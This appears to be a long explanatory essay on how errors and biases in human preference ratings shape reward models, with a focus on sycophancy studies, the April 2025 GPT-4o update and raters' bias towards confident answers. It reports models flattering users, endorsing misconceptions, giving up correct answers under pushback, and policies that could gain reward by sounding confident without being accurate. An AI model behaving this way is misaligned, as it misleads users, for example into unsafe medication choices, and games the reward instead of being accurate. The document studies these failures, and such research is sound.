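The biggest assumption is that the grader can recognise the flaw in new text. A 55 to 45 majority against unsafe ibuprofen advice helps only if the grader can distinguish it from safe ibuprofen advice, which requires connecting the drug with the user's blood pressure tablets. A grader that cannot make this connection might learn to score ibuprofen advice slightly lower in general, or learn nothing useful. We need experiments on trained graders, not just arithmetic, to find out whether they can extend raters' judgments in this way.

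The calculation also assumes that nobody finds errors that aren't there. Suppose 10% of raters catch the real flaw in E and another 10% wrongly suspect one in C. If the other 80% split evenly, each answer gets half the votes, and the ratings no longer favor C. Beck and colleagues' slower participants raised more false alarms, so this could happen with conscientious raters too.

Raters who notice a flaw may also decide it is minor and pick E anyway. This lowers the effective detection rate, which counts only the cases where noticing the flaw changes the rater's vote.

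A subtler assumption is about why raters prefer E. Suppose 70% of unaware raters prefer E only because it is warmer, and the dataset also includes warm answers that are correct. Between two correct answers, the warmer one wins 70% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.85 points. The warm but flawed answer leads a plain, correct one by only 0.53 points. Between a flawed answer and an equally warm correct one, the flawed answer wins 45% of the time and trails by 0.20 points. A grader that can separate warmth from accuracy would therefore give the highest score to an answer with both, and would deduct between 0.2 and 0.3 points for the flaw. It would still score the dangerous warm answer above the safe plain one, but the policy could score higher by being both warm and correct.

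Missed errors do not average out in this way when raters like the flaw itself. If an answer pleases people by endorsing a false belief, or sounds authoritative because it leaves out a necessary doubt, correcting it removes the appeal. No version of the answer has the appeal without the flaw, so the grader cannot learn from the dataset to separate them. The middle row of the first table is then a reward for the flaw itself. In the painkiller example, the appeal and the flaw can be separated, because a friendly and well-organised answer could just as easily recommend paracetamol.

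### Flipped labels as a test

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels support the idea that labeling errors can average out. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reported that reward models were fairly robust when 30% of labels were flipped, although their predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% as noise increased. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that training on preferences still helped at 45% noise, but that performance fell faster as noise rose. Below 30% noise, another ten points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points, while above 40% the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.

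When Wu swapped half the labels at random, the gaps between the grader's scores centred on zero, as the formula predicts for an even split (P = 0.5). The grader did not learn the opposite of what raters preferred, and it made no more confident mistakes than before.

In a larger test, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained much smaller graders on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each grader then picked the best of many answers, and the large model scored that pick. In a noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Performance still improved with more data along the same kind of curve, though the curve fit the results slightly less well. Aouad and colleagues suspect that the grader needs extra samples before the noise averages out.

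In their theory, the best achievable improvement grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%.

These results do not test the pessimistic case, in which raters choose the worse answer more than half the time. Aouad and colleagues generated their noise with the Bradley–Terry formula, which always gives the better answer a more than even chance of winning. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains reward models on graded preferences, does not test this case with its "systematic shift" noise either. The shift moves a label one level up or down with equal probability, so on average it favours neither answer.

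The 2024 study of preference noise concluded that the rate of errors matters and their type does not, since three types did similar harm at the same rate. But a dataset's overall error rate is an average over every kind of comparison. If raters mislabel 63% of the comparisons that contain a hidden drug error, and these make up 1% of the dataset, those mistakes add less than one percentage point to the overall rate. The dataset could have a low overall error rate even though most of its labels on this subject were wrong.

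Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore let the error rate vary from pair to pair. If p is the true probability that raters prefer an answer and ε is the chance that something flips the label, the observed preference is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The signal vanishes at ε = 0.5 and reverses above it. If a fully informed rater would always choose C, then ε equals (1 − d)q, and the two formulas have the same turning point. This fits an older theoretical result. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proved that, under certain conditions, learners can recover the best classifier even when error rates differ between items. When errors are equally likely whichever label is correct, the main condition is that they stay in the minority on every item, and a shared blind spot violates this condition.

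Wu's test with swaps on the closest pairs more closely resembles a blind spot, because it concentrated the errors. The smaller grader reversed 40% of rankings, more than the 30% of pairs that Wu had corrupted, so the damage spread to other kinds of pair. When Wu instead swapped the 30% with the widest gaps, the grader reversed only 23% and kept most of the signal. A grader uses the same parameters for every pair, so it doesn't fit each kind of flaw separately, although the formula assumes it does. Errors on one subject can therefore affect rankings on others, and correct labels elsewhere can also limit those errors.

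### Careful raters and coin tosses

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model raters in a way that exactly matches the optimistic case. For each comparison, a rater either judges carefully, with probability η, or picks an answer at random. A careful rater's choice follows the population's preferences. If all careful raters would choose C, E wins only through random picks, with probability (1 − η)/2. This is the detection formula with q = 0.5 and η in place of d.

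In this model, carelessness can shrink an answer's lead but not reverse it. If the population prefers an answer with probability p, the observed rate differs from an even split by η(p − 0.5), which has the same sign as p − 0.5 for any η above zero. A developer whose raters were careful on only one item in ten would still learn the right order with enough ratings.

But careful raters can still miss an error. If most people who study both painkiller answers closely still choose ibuprofen, the model treats that as the population's true preference. Liu and colleagues define it that way because people can legitimately disagree about many comparisons, and no true label exists for those. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but it means the model can't count a choice as a mistake if most careful people make it.

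The distinction affects how developers check raters. One method is to have an expert inspect a sample of each rater's work. Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of four preference datasets, an expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 samples to judge reliably whether a rater was committed, because most of the comparisons were close calls. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, that could mean inspecting a few hundred every week, which is so much work that the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

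One proposed check is to give raters some items twice and see whether the two labels match. A rater who tosses a coin matches half the time. A rater who labels 80% of items carefully and consistently, and guesses on the rest, matches 90% of the time. This check needs no expert and works well even when raters' tastes differ. In calculations for the proposal, it beat even an optimistic estimate of what experts could achieve across a wide range of sample sizes.

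A consistency check would miss the painkiller error, but an expert would disagree with the mistaken rater almost every time the subject came up. So the cheaper check is better at finding people who aren't trying, while the expensive one can also find good-faith mistakes, provided the expert's sample includes enough of the relevant questions.

### Cleaning the labels

Developers can also try to remove bad labels after collecting them. Pan and colleagues ran a program that flags suspicious labels on several public datasets, and it flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer and 39% of Anthropic's data. Such programs look for labels that conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data. Mistakes that most raters share are part of that pattern, so these percentages are a poor measure of them.

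Pan and colleagues' training method has the same limitation. It compares each label with those on similar texts and leaves out the ones that fit worst, which helped their reward models outperform earlier methods on noisy data. This makes sense when the errors are slips of attention, but when raters share a blind spot, the labels that clash with the consensus include those from the few raters who noticed the problem. If 63 of 100 raters prefer the flawed answer, filtering for agreement would tend to remove correct labels and widen the flawed answer's lead.

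Xu and colleagues instead train a second model to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. When the estimate passes 50%, training can reverse the label, so in principle the method can correct bias as well as noise. The estimates are based on the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the language model being trained rates them. These clues may well help identify comparisons that tired people find hard, but they have no obvious connection with whether ibuprofen suits a particular patient.

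*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues against modeling all human error with one fixed level of reliability, because people's biases depend on context. Its correction improved reward learning even with imperfect bias detection. Developers still need a way to tell where raters are likely to go wrong, and for a blind spot that usually requires knowledge from outside the preference data.

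### Conditions that shift many raters together

The values of d and q can change, even for the same person. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could move many raters' preferences in the same direction. They propose that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide for long periods, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and that take longer to turn to practical help.

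If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises their chance of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall preference rate rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted score gap goes from zero to 0.12. The same three-point shift would raise the 45% in the first table to 48% and shrink the penalty from 0.20 to 0.08. A shift of more than five points would turn the penalty into a reward.

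Moods that vary independently around a stable average would cancel out as the data grew, but a persistent shift in one direction would not, even if no rater influenced another. Separately, correlation between raters reduces how much new information each additional label adds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who share vendors and schedules. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within groups, the 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. At that rate, matching 784 independent labels would take more than 16,000 raters giving one label each.

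The effect on preference data is still a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values for f, δ and the correlation only as illustrations, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also make five predictions, including that raters' preference for validating answers should grow with their exposure to distressing content. Testing this prediction would require rater records that companies do not publish.

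Outsiders could run the proposed audit, which looks for the expected pattern in models' answers. It gives each model 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and ambiguous safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each. If the hypothesis is right, the extra validation should appear mainly where users are distressed, whereas a model trained simply to be pleasant should be warmer everywhere. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of one openly available model, mainly to test whether the measurements are reliable. Even a clear positive result would not establish the cause, because a company might have made its chatbot more comforting on purpose.

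A routine test of the grader would not settle this either. Developers usually check a grader against comparisons they kept out of its training data. If the same strained raters labelled those comparisons, a grader that had learned the shift in their judgments would match their labels more often than one that had not.

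## Agreement with the user in preference data

Suppose the patient with the sore back had written, "Ibuprofen is the safest painkiller to take with my tablets, isn't it?" Answering yes would please the patient by confirming a mistaken belief. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters a user who needs correction or qualification. The usual explanation is that raters favour agreement, graders learn to reward it, and policies learn to supply it. Several studies from 2026 suggest that this explanation is incomplete.

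### The 2023 evidence

Much of the evidence that raters favor agreement with the user comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic. The researchers first tested five chatbots of the time. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

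The team then looked for a cause in Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in pairs not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

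Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though an authoritative tone predicted preferences better in some versions of the analysis. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which is a score difference of 0.24 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Raters also favoured truthful answers, all else being equal.

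The regression doesn't show what raters do when truth and agreement conflict. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of agreement, so an answer that confirms a user's correct belief counts as agreement in the same way as one that confirms a conspiracy theory.

A second experiment compared three responses to each of 266 misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the user's mistake. The grader used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

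The 95% figure is probably high largely because the bare correction offered so little, since adding an explanation usually reversed the result. The endorsements also had an advantage because the team generated 4,096 of them per misconception and kept the one that another Anthropic grader scored highest. Factual error, as well as a preference for flattery, may explain the 45% figure. The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, so a grader built from a similar model may have failed to identify the hardest ones as false.

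Crowd workers also generally chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The mistakes were someone else's, so answers that endorsed them did not flatter the workers. The workers could not look anything up, and they may have been unable to tell a persuasive falsehood from a persuasive truth. That problem would call for better-informed raters.

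Using the grader to improve answers had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers had a model write up to 32 answers and kept the one the grader scored highest, the selected answers gave in less to users' wrong suggestions and repeated fewer of users' mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated more of users' mistakes, and its feedback on their work depended more on whether they said they liked the work. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and the researchers concluded that earlier training had probably contributed.

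In the harshest test, researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and had the Claude 2 grader pick the best of 4,096 answers on each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of its picks still endorsed the mistake, compared with about 25% for an ideal grader that always preferred the truth. The Claude 2 grader reduced sycophancy overall, but far less than it could have. It did better when the researchers inserted a user's request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, so it could recognise some of the sycophancy it normally let through.

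### When agreement is the right answer

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) checked whether the users in preference data had been right. They used an AI judge to identify the claims in a user's message and label each one as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported and so on. The judge then rated how far each answer agreed with the user, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). On two sets of examples that people had also labelled, the judge matched their verdicts on inappropriate agreement about 92% and 93% of the time.

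The team applied this to 41,783 examples from three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website voted between two answers, usually from different models. In Anthropic's data, crowd workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced the third dataset, Community Alignment, in which people in five countries chose among four answers. Its creators designed it to study differences in values.

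The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Margin | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

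Raters prefer agreement on average, but often when the user's claim is valid. In Anthropic's data, they favored agreement by 14.5 points on valid factual claims and 15.1 on valid claims about the user's own actions or work, compared with 3.4 on invalid moral claims. The 2023 regression used the same data, so part of the preference it found came from raters rewarding answers that confirmed true claims.

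That does not explain everything. On contested moral claims, where a good answer would usually set out both sides, the margin was 14.7 points in Anthropic's data and 19.6 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that even when raters reward agreement for good reasons, a model trained on their ratings could learn to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

They also counted answers that agreed with users who needed correcting. Preferred answers did this more often than the alternatives, by 2.3 points in Anthropic's data, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps look negligible partly because, in most comparisons, both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so the rater could not choose between them on that basis.

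The relevant comparisons are those in which exactly one answer agreed inappropriately with the user. They made up about 15% of Anthropic's data, and raters chose the sycophantic answer in 58% of them (8.8% of all comparisons, versus 6.4% for the other answer). The equivalent figure is 55% for Chatbot Arena and about 50% for Community Alignment. A reward model trained only on those comparisons in Anthropic's data would score the sycophantic answer about 0.32 points higher. The sycophantic answers may also have been better in other ways, so this difference is not a clean measure of how much raters like sycophancy.

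Raters were harsher on the opposite mistake, challenging a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two answers did this, voters picked it 26% of the time. This could be because voters knew the subject and recognised the bad correction, or because they disliked any contradiction, which would also lead them to favour sycophantic answers.

All these figures depend on AI judges, which often disagreed. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other models as judges, any two judges agreed on which answer was more validating, or that the answers tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. The overall margins stayed positive with every judge, and Community Alignment's was always the smallest. Random mistakes by a judge would tend to shrink a margin, so the true margins could be somewhat larger.

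### Who is doing the rating

Chatbot Arena voters and Community Alignment raters differed most on invalid moral claims, where the voters leaned strongly towards agreement and the raters did not. One plausible reason is that Chatbot Arena voters pick whichever answer they personally like, often to a question they asked themselves. Someone who has just defended reading a partner's messages may dislike being told it is wrong and vote for the other answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment raters may have thought more explicitly about values when judging.

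Other research supports the idea that people judge differently when the answer is about them. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either affirmed them or did not. People trusted and preferred the affirming model, even though it made them less inclined to apologise or take responsibility. The study also tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge whether the poster behaved badly. When the strangers had ruled against the poster, the models still affirmed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time. Like the crowd workers who mostly chose corrections in 2023, the strangers had no personal stake in the answer.

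However, the datasets differ in other ways that could produce the contrast. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who seem unwilling to hear disagreement, and raters generally preferred more agreement in such conversations. When users made invalid claims but seemed open to correction, the margin was −3.5 points in Chatbot Arena, slightly favoring the more challenging answer, and +4.1 in Community Alignment. The mix of users may therefore matter as much as the instructions they get.

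The datasets also differ in the answers they compare. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, so the more agreeable answer may also come from the more capable one. In Community Alignment, 70% of comparisons had no difference in agreement, which limits how large the margin can be. Among comparisons where agreement did differ, the more agreeable answer won 59% in both Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data, and 52% in Community Alignment.

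Language is a less likely explanation, at least for the overall result, because Community Alignment's margin was only +0.7 among comparisons in English. Among its American raters, the margin was +10.1 on invalid factual claims but −14.2 on contested claims that users made about themselves. Americans made too few comparisons on invalid moral claims to report a figure.

Chance may also account for some of the contrast. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a margin based on only 100 could easily be off by 15 points either way. So the −2.3 is compatible with no preference, and the +23.4 may overstate the true margin. A cleaner test would be to show the same pairs of answers to people working under each set of instructions.

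### How a small preference could grow

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited labels and did not train a model on them, so their margins show an incentive and not its result. That result depends heavily on how hard developers train. Suppose two answers are identical except that one endorses the user's mistake, and the grader gives that one an extra 0.24 points, the largest effect of a single feature in the 2023 regression. If training fully maximised the score minus the drift penalty, it would multiply the odds of the endorsement by

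e^(0.24 / β)

where β is the weight on the penalty. A policy that endorsed the mistake 10% of the time at the start would do so 12% of the time with β = 1, but 55% of the time with β = 0.1.

Real training usually stops well short of that maximum. The same regression found a reward for truthfulness, which would offset some or all of agreement's advantage when the user is wrong. Still, the calculation shows why a preference of only a few points is not reassuring by itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives more general conditions under which training amplifies raters' bias towards agreement.

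### Sycophancy before preference training

If raters' preferences were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply when preference training begins. Developers typically pretrain a base model to predict text, then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on example answers, and then begin preference training. Some add a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. A few developers publish the model after each stage, which lets outsiders see where a behaviour appears.

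*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy in three small open models before and after preference training. Its three tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, echoes the user's opinions, and validates people too readily when they ask for advice. The table gives the scores.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
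| Abandoning correct answers | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Echoing opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validating users in personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. On personal advice, for instance, fine-tuning had already raised SmolLM3's score from 41.2% in the base model to 76.6%. The largest late increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's score for echoing opinions, came from training with automatic checks, which used no preference data.

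Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers in each model, and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. Fine-tuning and preference data triggered it to a broadly similar degree, but training used between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four datasets that triggered it most were all for fine-tuning. Within the preference data, though, the preferred answers triggered it more than the rejected ones in all three models, so the preference pairs favoured sycophancy even where tests showed no increase.

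Other researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about where sycophancy starts. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that those researchers were measuring two different behaviours. The team tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions.

The first behaviour is deferring to a claim made alongside the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model did this, and each deferred more to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources, with the direction of ten key comparisons between suggestions matching in 196 of 200 cases.

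The second behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects without offering a reason. Base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even at the same level of certainty. The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A model switches to the user's suggested answer only if the suggestion shifts its preference by more than its original answer's lead over the suggested one. Post-training made those leads 2 to 20 times larger, so a model could change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

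*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the widest survey, covering 741 saved versions from 30 training histories. The researchers wrote a moral verdict into the assistant's side of a conversation, then had the user disagree. Most models already yielded to the user before fine-tuning. Between the base model and the released one, the extra chance of abandoning the verdict typically rose or fell by about 11 percentage points.

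This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models stick to their answers, possibly because the two studies tested different kinds of answer. Yao and colleagues used factual answers that the models had got right themselves, whereas Huang and Cai supplied the moral verdict. A base model may be more likely to abandon a moral judgment that somebody else wrote for it.

Huang and Cai found a second change that average scores hid: fine-tuning and preference training largely shaped which questions a released model yielded on most. For Tülu 3 8B, they first predicted this pattern from how an earlier version answered without any pressure. Adding data on where the model yielded just after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while the same data from another model, trained differently from the same base, removed only 19%. Some of this is expected, because the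 version after preference training is only one step from release. Still, preference training could change which users get bad advice without changing the average score.

These studies measure the policy, and a policy's score is weak evidence of what its reward favours. SmolLM3 already echoed users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training, so even a strong reward for agreement had little room to raise the score. A flat score could mean that the reward slightly favoured agreement, was neutral, or penalised agreement too weakly to change the policy. A direct test of the reward is to compare a grader's scores for a correction and an endorsement, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2023.

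Most of these models had no separate grader to test, because their preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a close variant, which adjusts the policy directly to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier, through the fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues note that leading chatbots, which had themselves been preference-trained, wrote a sizeable share of these examples. A model could pick up habits from them that raters had originally encouraged in another model. As a first check, the team applied the same measurement to a separate set of human preferences, which triggered the sycophancy pattern less than either kind of training data did.

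### Preference pairs that no rater judged

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are a poor test of human raters because other AI models made the choices in their preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes both datasets. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers used an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as the preferred one and an answer from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the rejected one. GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers in another 125,000 pairs, and the last 10,000 were synthetic conversations. For Tülu 3, a GPT model judged all the pairs.

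Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3 than Yang and colleagues did. They asked the model questions it could answer correctly, then challenged it in 11 ways. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly. Yang and colleagues also found an increase in OLMo 3 and a fall in Tülu 3 when users pushed back on correct answers.

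The cause was which models had written the answers. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training OLMo 3 only on pairs of their answers raised its sycophancy rate to 35%. When the labels were reversed, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

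The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% involved more than one exchange, and a user corrected the assistant on a fact in just 11. None showed the assistant giving in to a wrong objection. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

The policy picked up a sycophantic habit from the model that wrote the winning answers, although those answers did not show it. This differs from the problem described in the objection to quick ratings, because nobody overlooked or preferred a sycophantic answer. Even a careful expert who read every pair would have found nothing to mark down.

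Something similar could happen with human raters. Blank and colleagues found that larger and more capable models often gave in more, and people may prefer these models' answers because they are better written. But the experiments used DPO and similar methods, so they do not show whether training with a separate reward model would produce the same tendency.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One well-known episode involved ratings from users instead of hired raters. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

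OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

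A thumbs-up takes even less effort than a crowd worker's comparison. The user judges a single answer on its own, and that answer may flatter them. As OpenAI noted, a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But a user who is pleased to hear that a bad plan is brilliant has no reason to give one.

The company had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. Its automated tests generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers, who talk at length with each new model, did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

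OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's vague unease. It released the new version, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

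Quick ratings may miss sycophancy partly because it is easier to see across many conversations than in one. A single warm answer can look kind, so a user rating it has little reason to object. Someone who talks to the model for hours and sees it praise good and bad ideas alike is more likely to notice the pattern.

The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the thumbs ratings while keeping the other changes. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect without any further training. Placing a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

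OpenAI also did not say what its primary reward signal consisted of. If it relied on comparisons by hired raters, their judgments were limiting the sycophancy that user feedback encouraged. OpenAI said it would keep using feedback from users, but would also let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when those concerns rest on testers' impressions and the trial results look good.

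## Confident errors and hedged answers

Suppose a chatbot tells the patient with the sore back either "Ibuprofen is fine with your tablets" or "I'm not certain, but ibuprofen should be fine with your tablets". Both answers are wrong, but the second does less harm because it gives the patient a reason to check. A rater sees the difference in tone immediately, but has to look up the drug interaction to learn that both are wrong.

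Confidence is a good test of what a reward model learns from quick ratings. If raters reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is right, the reward model can learn to do the same. A policy could then raise its score by sounding more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Fewer errors spotted in assertive answers

The crowd workers who caught roughly one in five factual errors were reading answers in the models' ordinary style. Hosking and colleagues also gave five language models hidden instructions about tone, including one to sound cautious and uncertain, as if they did not know the topic, and another to sound authoritative and persuasive, as if they knew it very well. These instructions might change how often the models made mistakes, so the researchers also checked a subset of answers themselves.

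| Instruction about tone | Crowd workers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowd workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the gap between their error rates of 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers and may be chance. The crowd's marks alone would make the assertive answers look three times as reliable as the cautious ones, which the researchers' checks do not support.

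The 57% may be too high, because a timid tone could have made a poor first impression and led some workers to mark errors that were not there. But if the last column is even roughly right, tone has a large effect on the detection rate. At a detection rate of 9%, a wrong answer outscores a correct one if just over 55% of the people who miss the error prefer it, whereas at 57% it would lose even if all of them did.

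Tone also affected how often crowd workers noticed repetition. They marked it in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For answers in the ordinary style, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. Readers can spot repetition without looking anything up, so the effort of checking facts cannot be the whole explanation. Assertive writing may make people read less critically, although the 10.5% represents only about six answers.

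Answers that people found more assertive also got higher quality scores from a separate group, with a correlation of 0.68. This does not show which caused which. Raters may reward an assertive tone, or good answers may simply come across as assertive. The instructions provide some evidence that tone matters, since assertive answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious answers scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also made answers shorter and raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and people dislike refusals for other reasons. (The error rates in the table leave refusals out.)

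An answer can score well without sounding assertive. Answers from Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than equally well-rated answers from Llama 2 13B Chat. Hosking and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have made Llama 2 more assertive, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish that.

### Emphasis and doubt

People who prefer confident answers may like emphatic wording or dislike expressions of doubt. To separate these explanations, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared plain statements with emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's...") and hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's..."). They used the four preference datasets behind a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project.

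Raters preferred plain text to emphatic text and slightly disliked hedging. Emphatic wording appeared in 2.72% of preferred texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, and raters chose plain text 9% more often than emphatic text when comparing the two. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text.

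The reward model's scores differed much more. When Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with answers in each style, plain answers averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

That comparison exaggerates how far the grader had diverged from its raters. The texts in the datasets were often long, and a hedge was one of many features. The test answers were only openings, such as "I think it's", with no city after them. Raters would rarely have seen anything like that, so the grader had little basis for scoring it. Still, in at least one setting, the grader turned the raters' mild dislike of hedging into a heavy penalty.

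Penalizing hedging can by itself make a chatbot sound confident, because people read plain statements as confident. In another experiment, 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's answer, then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was emphatic or plain. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

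The researchers then let new groups play 50 rounds with feedback. When the system's tone matched its accuracy throughout, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In a second version, the system gave five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and used the right tone in the rest. These players made the right decision in only 86% of the well-matched rounds. Five needless hedges on correct answers caused no such lasting drop, and those players reached 98%. A 2025 follow-up, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, extended this work from English to other languages, including German, Japanese and Mandarin.

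### The same answer with a higher number
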